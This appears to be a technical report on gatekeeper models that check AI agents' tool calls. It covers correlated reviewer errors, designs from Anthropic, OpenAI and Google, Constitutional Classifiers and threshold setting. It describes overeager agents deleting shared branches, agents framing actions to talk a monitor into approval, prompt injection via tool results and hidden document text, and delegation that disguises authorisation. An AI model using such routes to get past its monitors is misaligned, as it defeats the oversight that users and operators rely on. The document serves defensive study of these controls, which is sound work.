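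The threshold in that experiment may have been three approvals rather than four. Watts and Sokol report that their simpler formula predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2%, but with their published approval rates, the formula gives those figures for a threshold of three. For a threshold of four, it gives 3.7% and 0.35%, far below the rates they observed.

Watts and Sokol also estimated the cost of making failures even rarer. If checkers were equally likely to approve any bad answer, cutting failures tenfold on the maths problem would add about 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer. But some bad answers are more convincing than others, and additional checkers tend to approve the same ones. Allowing for this raised the added cost to 9.9 times that of an unchecked answer.

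### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The calculations for three reviewers assumed that one reviewer's mistake says nothing about whether another will make it too. The correlation between their errors, written ρ, measures how far this is from true. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate reviewers always err together. For two reviewers that each miss a share *p* of harmful actions, the share that both miss is

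p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the rate under independence, and the second is the increase from shared mistakes. With *p* at 10%, independent reviewers would both miss 1% of harmful actions. A correlation of 0.5 adds 4.5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9), for a total of 5.5%. The second reviewer then catches less than half of what the first one misses, although it catches 90% of harmful actions overall.

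With three reviewers, the correlation between pairs does not determine how often all three err together. To calculate that rate, the table uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False blocks, independent errors | Misses, ρ = 0.5 | False blocks, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
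| Three reviewers, any may veto | 0.1% | 5.9% | 3.85% | 3.6% |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 2.8% | 0.12% | 8.8% | 1.7% |

When reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote is hardly better than one reviewer and costs three times as much to run. Letting any reviewer veto still cuts misses by more than half, but the remaining rate is almost 40 times what it would be if their errors were independent. Correlated errors do reduce the total number of false blocks under this rule, though, because the reviewers wrongly object to some of the same actions.

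Language models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they are wrong on the same question and can't be used as ρ in the formula. For two gatekeepers that can only approve or block, the equivalent figure would always be 100%, because each decision has only one wrong answer.

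Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of questions, however different they are. If the trend continues, three more capable reviewers will each be more accurate than the ones they replace, but their errors will be less independent.

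A gatekeeper may also be lenient towards a primary model that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ directly by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another and comparing their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, was 0.39. Under a standard formula, *k* judges are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 votes, and three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7.

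The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two related datasets it did worse than the best judge. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of questions. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer, so a panel's unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it would be if its judges were independent.

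Choosing models from different companies helped Kohli's panel only slightly. The correlation averaged 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

A larger panel had similarly correlated errors, but voting worked better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges checked labels for online shopping products. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, a much wider gap than Kohli found. Whether diversity helps evidently depends on the task and the models.

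A majority vote can also discard a correct answer that one of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Giving each reviewer a veto would let a single correct objection block an output, but a single mistaken objection would block it too.

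These studies all used questions or labels, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the same effect for gatekeepers of tool calls, using 560 actions that a gatekeeper should block. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. The formula for two reviewers therefore gives a correlation of 0.43.

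Adding a third Claude model, which missed 17% on its own, only reduced the number of actions missed by every judge from 29 to 26, or 4.6%. If the three models' errors had been independent, they would have all missed about one action. Any reviewer could veto an action in this arrangement, and the 4.6% miss rate is much closer to the table's figure for correlated errors than to 0.1%.

Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 21 of those 26 actions, eight of them by escalating to a person. Yang does not conclude from this that pipelines should mix models from different companies. The GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with poor records, and a DeepSeek judge, tested with better records, shared about as many mistakes with the Claude judges as they shared with one another.

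Combining different kinds of check worked better. A set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, missed 13.4% of the actions. The rules and one of the Claude judges together missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent. Internal probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its text, also err more independently than external classifiers.

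Yang's data were too limited to establish that the rules and the judges err independently, and nobody in the tests tried to defeat both at once. Independence also helps little if a check misses too much, and the rules missed 53% on a set of cloud-computing and infrastructure actions they were not written for.

Researchers do not agree on why the models' errors coincide. One explanation is that the models are too similar. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points to shared training data, design choices and evaluation methods, even among models from different developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in another script, which the output classifier cannot read if the input classifier cannot.

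Another explanation is that some cases are hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a case, and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall, and much less on some datasets. Yang measured difficulty by how often other reviewers got a case wrong, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to it, depending on the method. If reviewers miss cases because they share a blind spot, a different kind of reviewer may catch them. But if a case is hard because the text of a command doesn't show whose branches it will delete, any reviewer that sees only the command will struggle, and giving the reviewers more information would help more.

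## What does the gatekeeper see, and when does it act?

More information can also make a gatekeeper easier to mislead, because the primary model wrote or fetched most of it. For example, a list of the team's branches might help the gatekeeper judge the delete command by showing who created each one. But anyone who can create a branch can choose its name, and could use that name to mislead the gatekeeper.

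Designers therefore have to choose which actions the gatekeeper checks and how much of the surrounding record it reads. Four deployed systems differ in these choices. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review check coding agents. The User Alignment Critic in Google's Chrome browser checks an agent that clicks and types on web pages for the user. Semantic governance policies, a Google Cloud service that was still in preview in November 2026, check agents that companies build themselves.

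### One request through Claude Code

Claude Code sorts tool calls into three tiers, and the gatekeeper sees only the third. The first tier is read-only actions, which Claude Code allows without review. In the branch example, the agent starts with one of these when it lists the branches on the server. The second tier is edits to files inside the project, such as removing the old branch names from a script. Claude Code allows these at once because the user can see and reverse them with version control. However, the gatekeeper reviews edits to a few files that affect how the machine or the agent behaves, such as the command line's startup settings.

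Most other actions belong to the third tier, including shell commands that change something (such as the delete command), web requests, edits outside the project and starting another agent.

The user's rules can still keep a command from reaching the gatekeeper. Claude Code suspends rules that would allow almost anything, such as approval for every command that starts the Python interpreter, but it keeps narrower ones. A form of Git's "push" command deletes a branch on a server, so a user who has pre-approved everything beginning "git push" could let the deletion through unreviewed. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that narrow rules can let destructive commands through. It also describes a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the gatekeeper, which adds a delay each time.

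If no rule matches, the gatekeeper receives its standing instructions, the lists of what to block and allow, the user's messages, and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's remarks to the user or the list of branches that git printed. By November 2026, the default gatekeeper was Claude Sonnet 5.

It works as a cascade, in which a fast first check sends only suspicious cases to a slower one. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no in a single token (a word or part of a word) and is instructed to err towards blocking. An action that passes runs immediately. The deletion would probably not pass, so the same model would check it again, this time with an instruction to reason before deciding. The rest of the input is identical, so the server can reuse most of its earlier processing.

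In Anthropic's test on its employees' traffic, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the slower second stage cut that to 0.4%. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, about 850 would go to the second stage, which would clear about 810. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

In the second stage, the gatekeeper has to work out what the command would do. If the agent had put the deletion into a script and asked to run it, the gatekeeper's instructions would require it to judge the script's contents. The gatekeeper then looks for a rule against the action, an exception to that rule, and the user's authorisation.

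The deletion is a problem because it is irreversible and the agent chose which branches to delete. Using the shared server is not a problem, because the gatekeeper trusts servers that were already configured for the project when the session began. Some rules block an action whatever the user has said, and the built-in one concerns sending data out. The user can override rules against destructive actions by asking for the exact action.

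"Clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches from the server, so the gatekeeper blocks the deletion. In a similar example from Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on a server, but "clean up the repo" does not. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reason the agent receives for a block is now usually just the name of the rule it broke. If the user then names the branches to delete from the server, the gatekeeper can allow the same command.

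The gatekeeper can block this deletion without information about who owns the branches, because its decision depends only on whether anyone asked for it. This works well against an overeager agent, but the gatekeeper would also block the command if every branch belonged to the user and had been inactive for years.

### Where the other systems put the check

In Codex, the sandbox's limits determine what needs review. Deleting a branch on a server, for example, requires network access, which the default sandbox does not allow, so the agent has to ask the reviewer for permission. The reviewer also handles edits outside the permitted folders, first visits to a website, and calls to connected apps that require approval. To operate another program on the user's screen, Codex still has to ask the user for access to that program.

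Most actions run inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't see them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could act there without the reviewer noticing, and say this risk needs other kinds of monitoring.

Claude Code's tiers depend on designers predicting which kinds of command are dangerous, and Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will inevitably be incomplete. The sandbox has an advantage here because it can stop a command from reaching the network without recognising it. But users can exempt commands from the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside it.

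Chrome's critic checks every action before the browser carries it out. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads the page and chooses the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. The critic then decides whether that step serves the user's stated goal. If the critic rejects it, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

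A variant of the critic also checks any new site before the agent visits it, even when the page itself triggers the navigation. This check is part of a wider system that limits which sites the agent can use. Checking every step makes more sense in a browser than in a coding project, because the user may be logged in to a bank or email account and version control cannot undo a payment. Chrome is also designed to ask the user before purchases, messages and other consequential steps.

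Google's semantic governance policies put the check between the model and the program that runs its tool calls. Software called Agent Gateway intercepts the model's response before the program receives it. If the response contains a tool call, a judge model compares the call with what the user asked for and with rules that administrators have written in plain English. If the call fails either test, the program receives a message instead of the call, saying that it was denied and why.

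*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. Under one rule, the agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. In another case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

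Because the gateway sits outside the agent, companies can use it with models from several developers, and one gateway can cover agents in many projects. According to Google's documentation, administrators must set the gateway to match the address of each model service their agents call. Pogorelec also notes that the judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. A company whose agent streams its responses would have to turn streaming off to get a verdict on the agent's tool calls.

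Anthropic has been moving the check in Claude Code to a similar place. In many sessions, its servers now review tool calls as part of the primary model's requests, so Claude Code no longer has to send a separate request to the gatekeeper. But an earlier check leaves more time for the action to change before it runs. For instance, users can install scripts that edit a tool call before it runs. If a script edits the call after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the call because the verdict applied to the original version.

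A command can also do things while it runs that its text did not reveal. Claude Code limits this for network access. A sandboxed command starts with no network access, so the agent has to list the sites it needs. The gatekeeper reviews that list once, along with the command, and the sandbox then blocks all other connections. With an option called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls, and the gatekeeper reviews the program once but not the individual calls.

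### How much to show the gatekeeper

The four systems differ most in how much of the record their gatekeepers read.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Chrome's critic | Semantic governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's words | Yes | Yes | The stated goal | Yes |
| Agent's messages | No | Those the user can see | No | Yes, in the chat history |
| Tool results or page content | No | Yes, where relevant | No | Not specified |
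| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No | No | Not specified |
| Other inputs | Project instructions, trusted sites, state of the project | Security policy, the reviewer's own read-only checks | Metadata about the action | Administrators' rules, list of tools |
| What the agent gets after a veto | Usually the name of the rule | A rationale | Feedback for a new plan | A rationale |

The entries for Claude Code describe the requests that it sends to the gatekeeper itself, not the newer reviews on Anthropic's servers.

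Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the gatekeeper sees because the agent might talk the gatekeeper into approving something. For example, an agent about to delete shared branches could write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier. An overeager agent may sincerely believe this.

The gatekeeper does not receive tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose the primary model reads a file that says to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and it tries to comply. The gatekeeper never sees the file, but it can see that passwords are about to leave the machine and that the user never asked for that. To succeed, an injected instruction has to get past the separate scanner that warns the primary model about suspicious content, divert the primary model, and produce a tool call that looks acceptable to a gatekeeper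 that has not read the instruction.

Chrome also has a scanner for injected instructions, but gives it more authority. The scanner runs while the planner is working and can prevent actions based on content it classifies as an attack.

The critic reads only metadata about the proposed action, so no text on a page reaches it directly. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still described it this way in August 2026. A hostile page can still influence which action the planner proposes, but the critic won't see any text on the page that argues for that action. Parker grants that the critic has less context than the planner but says its job is simpler, since it only approves or rejects. Even so, the right decision sometimes depends on what the page says. The critic may be able to tell that clicking a button fits the task of buying a T-shirt, but not that the small print beside the button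 adds a subscription.

Claude Code's gatekeeper has a similar blind spot. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the gatekeeper can't check whether the agent found that ID in a listing or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because it helps the gatekeeper resist injection.

Sometimes the agent can supply a missing fact by putting it in the tool call. Claude Code's gatekeeper blocks commands that delete a whole folder when the folder's name is in a variable whose value it can't see. If the agent tries again with the full path written out, the gatekeeper no longer has that reason to block the command. The path is more reliable than an explanation from the agent would be, because it determines what the computer deletes. If the agent wrote the wrong path, it would delete the wrong folder, but the gatekeeper would still have judged the command that actually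 ran.

Anthropic also compared several sets of inputs and settled on user messages and tool calls. When it added the agent's messages and tool results, the gatekeeper missed more of the overeager actions in a test set, all of which deserved a veto. When the gatekeeper saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. It couldn't tell a requested deletion from an unrequested one without the user's messages.

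This is useful but thin evidence that more context can hurt. Anthropic did not publish the figures for each version, and the test set held only 52 actions. Anthropic also added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the gatekeeper worse. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its actions favourably. Those are different problems, since a more capable gatekeeper might cope with a long record and still fall for a persuasive one. The test also concerned overeager agents, so it provides little evidence of how much hiding tool results helps against injection.

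OpenAI, by contrast, gives Codex's reviewer a shortened record that includes relevant tool results, so the reviewer could see where a job number came from or who had created the branches. The reviewer is also a Codex agent and can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Both the record and the results of these checks could contain hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving commands, but do not say which inputs misled it.

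Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection, and Claude Code did better. That result doesn't settle which choice is better, because the products ran different primary models and Anthropic's models resisted most of the attacks even without a gatekeeper.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that the gatekeeper should not see the primary model's hidden reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. The gatekeeper therefore loses some evidence, since reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind an innocent-looking action. Anthropic uses a separate monitor to read the reasoning. The monitor can catch a model that takes permitted actions for bad reasons, while the gatekeeper can still catch a forbidden action if the model hides its reasoning.

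### Facts from a source the agent doesn't control

The trade-off is less severe when neither the primary model nor an outsider writes the extra context. When a command could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code first checks git for any and passes the result to the gatekeeper, without involving the primary model. Organisations can also describe their trusted servers in settings, or install a script that attaches a note for the gatekeeper to a tool's result.

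In August 2026, Anthropic reported on attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had made against the gatekeeper. Anthropic had responded mainly by giving the gatekeeper more context, including the state of the project, whether a repository was public, and rules for handling sensitive data. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened gatekeeper caught about half of those it had previously missed. Extra context had hurt in the earlier comparison but helped here, probably because it came from a different source. The new rules may also have contributed.

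Sorting sources into trusted and untrusted is difficult. Claude Code's gatekeeper ignores its own settings when they come from a file in the project, because someone could add permissive rules to a project that others download. But it reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent that is often in the same project. This lets a team write "never force push" once and have both models follow it, but it also means the gatekeeper may read text the user didn't write.

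Semantic governance depends even more on the information people remember to supply. The rule about quarterly results applies until the company announces its earnings, but the judge doesn't have that date. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, advises putting such facts in the agent's instructions, which the judge reads.

A gatekeeper can also lose context it once had. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the gatekeeper treats this as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check. When a conversation gets too long for the model to take in, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary. If this removes the user's message, the restriction may be lost too. Anthropic recommends using a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

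### When the agent delegates

Agents often give parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of a model with their own instructions and conversation record. This causes problems for a gatekeeper that relies on the user's words.

Suppose the agent starts a subagent to delete the branches and tells it, "Delete these 14 branches from the shared server", followed by their names. In the subagent's record, this instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. A gatekeeper reading only that record would miss the user's vague four-word request and see one that names the action and every branch, which is the kind of explicit authorisation that overrides a rule against deletion.

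Claude Code therefore checks the task before the subagent starts. The gatekeeper can still see then that the agent, not the user, chose to delete 14 branches, and it can refuse to let the subagent begin. Claude Code also suspends any rules that would approve new subagents automatically, because they would skip this check. Agents working in parallel can send each other instructions, so the gatekeeper also reviews their messages before Claude Code delivers them.

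While the subagent works, its tool calls go through the same tiers as the main agent's. If its configuration specifies looser permissions, Claude Code ignores them.

The gatekeeper makes its last check when the subagent finishes, reading the final report together with the subagent's whole history of actions. This time it has to read an agent's prose, because the report itself could do harm. The task may have been harmless at the start, but the subagent could have read a hostile web page along the way. Even if the gatekeeper blocked every dangerous action that followed, the subagent could still repeat the page's instructions in its report, and the main agent might trust a report from its own subagent more than it would trust a web page.

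If the gatekeeper finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. If the gatekeeper is unavailable, the report arrives with a note telling the main agent to verify the work before acting on it. The check on return is therefore advisory and fails open, whereas the check on tool calls fails closed. Withholding the report would not undo anything the subagent had already done, and would waste useful work whenever the alarm was false. The biggest risk is that the main agent ignores the warning and acts on the report. The gatekeeper gets another chance to stop it if it uses a command that needs review, but an edit inside the project would go through unchecked.

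## How is a gatekeeper trained, and where should its threshold be set?

Claude Code's gatekeeper is a general-purpose model prompted with written instructions. This is the quickest way to get a gatekeeper, since a developer can change the policy by editing the instructions. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on labelled examples of what to allow and block. Or they can use a probe, a very small detector that checks the primary model's internal activity for signs of harm.

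Many gatekeepers give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold at which they block. A bad choice can make a good gatekeeper useless. In 2025, Anthropic tested a gatekeeper that none of its outside testers could reliably defeat, but it refused about 44% of the company's chatbot traffic.

### Prompts, training and probes

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard for developers who want to write their own policies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a text as input, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating and later revise its definition of cheating without retraining the model.

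The reasoning makes the model slow, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that on one internal test, the larger version got 46.3% of texts right and GPT-5 got 43.2%. Those figures look low because the test applies several policies at once and counts a text as right only if the model gets every policy right.

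OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced new policies in March, still written for gpt-oss-safeguard. Other developers have built models that work the same way. DynaGuard-8B, which *SafePyramid* (2026) tests alongside OpenAI's model, reads a numbered list of rules and answers PASS or FAIL. *LPG* (2026) found that writing out their reasoning makes gatekeepers more than ten times slower, and proposes compressing some of that reasoning into the model's internal states.

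Fine-tuning is the older method. An early example was Meta's Llama Guard (2023), a language model fine-tuned to sort users' prompts and chatbots' replies into categories of harm. With enough labelled examples, a small model can match a much larger one. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared models on decisions that business software uses AI to make, such as which of 150 kinds of request a customer is making. A fine-tuned model with under half a billion parameters was right 95.3% of the time. Gemma-4-31B, over 60 times larger but given no labelled examples, was right 94.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A small model not trained on the task was right 50.7% of the time.

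A linear probe is smaller still. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a score. The primary model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion. But the developer must be able to read the primary model's activations, and must train a new probe for each new primary model.

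Probes can also fail on text unlike their training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained several probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in very long prompts, where a few harmful lines hardly changed the average. A better probe averaged over ten tokens at a time and used the highest result. It missed 3% of the attacks in very long prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, missed 6%. When another model had disguised the requests, the better probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%. Google now uses probes in Gemini, and this work informed their design.

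### How Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are gatekeepers fine-tuned to screen for help with making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents them as a defense against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A person without expertise would need many correct answers in a row to build a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful.

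Training starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. Without a permitted list, the classifier would tend to refuse anything that sounded like chemistry.

A language model without safety training then writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, so nobody has to collect real requests from people trying to build weapons. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors to reduce false blocks. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate a new training set.

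Anthropic trains two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the primary model writes it, and after every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the software stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, but even a brief false alarm ends it. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually changed how they scored the classifier during training. At first they scored each estimate separately, which made training stable, and later they scored the highest estimate so far, which decides whether an answer gets cut off.

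A gatekeeper also depends on the software that stops flagged answers. In one case, the classifier correctly flagged the answers to a tester's prompts, but a bug let the software keep sending up to 128 tokens after the flag. As a result, the tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

The first version, which refused 44% of traffic, put safety ahead of everything else. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours trying to break it, with up to $15,000 on offer. None of their reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

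For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, a longer permitted list and new thresholds. Anthropic reports that jailbreaks in automated tests succeeded 4.4% of the time, down from 86% without the classifiers. It also reports one universal jailbreak from a bug-bounty programme. The classifiers raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. General models prompted to do the same job did worse on all three measures.

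The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points. The classifiers behind that figure also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the wider constitution, the false-block rate was about 1.74%.

### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that reading prompts and answers separately left gaps. An answer in code can look innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the user propose the code, and a harmful request can be hard to recognise until the model starts answering it. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This cost 50% more to run.

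They then built a cascade to reduce compute. A smaller classifier, which needed about a third as much compute, read every exchange and passed roughly 10% of them to the larger one. The cascade therefore used about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute, so passing on fewer exchanges would hardly help, and any further saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

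One such gatekeeper is a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the primary model. During training, its developers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not flag a whole answer. They also gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely harmful, so it didn't learn to flag the harmless openings of harmful answers. On about 7,000 exchanges with human testers, the probe did almost as well as a larger classifier, though it flagged more harmless science questions.

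In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system decides those cases using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of queries. That includes any queries that deserved to be flagged, so the false-block rate can't be higher. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to computation and describes its refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older two-classifier design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the earlier cascade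 refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

The evidence that the new system is harder to defeat is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time.

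### Deriving the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that an output is harmful, C_harm the cost of a miss and C_block the cost of a false block. Allowing the output has an expected cost of *p* × C_harm, because it does damage only if it is harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_harm)

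If missing a harmful output is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is a 1/1,001 probability of harm, or about 0.1%. The gatekeeper should then block an output that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, because its 0.2% probability of harm is above the threshold.

In the shared branches example, suppose the user needs one minute to confirm the request after a false block, and a wrongful deletion loses the team a working day, or 480 minutes. The threshold is then 1/481, or about 0.2%. But if a false block ends an unattended job and wastes eight hours, both errors lose the same amount of time and the threshold rises to 50%. A gatekeeper that returns the action for another try can therefore be much stricter than one that ends the session.

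The gatekeeper can also escalate an output to a person. If asking costs C_ask and the person always decides correctly, the gatekeeper should allow the output when *p* is below C_ask/C_harm, block it when *p* is above 1 − C_ask/C_block, and ask in between. Rafe and Das credit Chow with working out this kind of trade-off between error and abstention in 1970. With costs of 1,000 for a miss, 1 for a false block and 0.1 for a question, the gatekeeper would ask whenever *p* is between 0.01% and 90%, but being asked that often would encourage people to approve outputs without thinking.

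### Why most blocks can be wrong

Because harmful outputs are usually rare, most of a gatekeeper's blocks can be mistakes even when its error rates are low. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and a gatekeeper misses 10% of harmful outputs and falsely blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. It blocks 90 harmful outputs and about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its 590 blocks are correct.

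| Case | Harmful outputs stopped | Harmless outputs stopped | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| No misses | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| False-block rate of 0.05% | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Only 10 harmful outputs in 100,000 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Catching every harmful output barely changes the share of blocks that are correct, but cutting false blocks tenfold raises it to 64%. The last row shows why a gatekeeper that looks precise in a test can be far less precise in use. Test sets often contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, but harmful cases are rarer in real traffic.

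A gatekeeper can be worth using even if most of its blocks are mistakes. If one false block counts as one unit of harm and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the 100 harmful outputs would do 100,000 units of harm without a gatekeeper. With it, ten misses and 500 false blocks do 10,500. If a miss is only five times as harmful as a false block, the totals are 500 units without the gatekeeper and 550 with it, so removing it would be better. The two totals are equal when a miss is about 5.6 times as harmful as a false block.

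### Turning scores into decisions

The threshold formula uses the true probability that an output is harmful, which may differ from the gatekeeper's score. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples learns probabilities for that mixture. If it scores an output at 50%, the output looks equally typical of both groups, so the probability of harm stays at the base rate. If one output in 1,000 is harmful in real use, that probability is about 0.1%. When a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, 0.1% is also the right threshold on the true probability, so the developer should set the threshold on this classifier's score at about 50%.

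Some gatekeepers' scores are too close together to allow a sensible threshold. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard on instructions for robots. The model's scores clustered so close to the maximum of 1 that the threshold was within a hundred-millionth of it. Some verdicts therefore depended on random variation between runs, so the researchers ran each instruction three times and took the majority verdict.

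Developers can avoid some of these problems by setting the threshold from measured error rates. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false blocks. One of these limits allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

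Kramár and colleagues instead weighted the two error rates, giving the false-block rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. A single miss can still count for much more than a single false block when ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a one-point rise in the false-block rate affects about 10,000 times as many prompts as a one-point rise in the miss rate, so these weights imply that one miss is as bad as about 1,000 false blocks.

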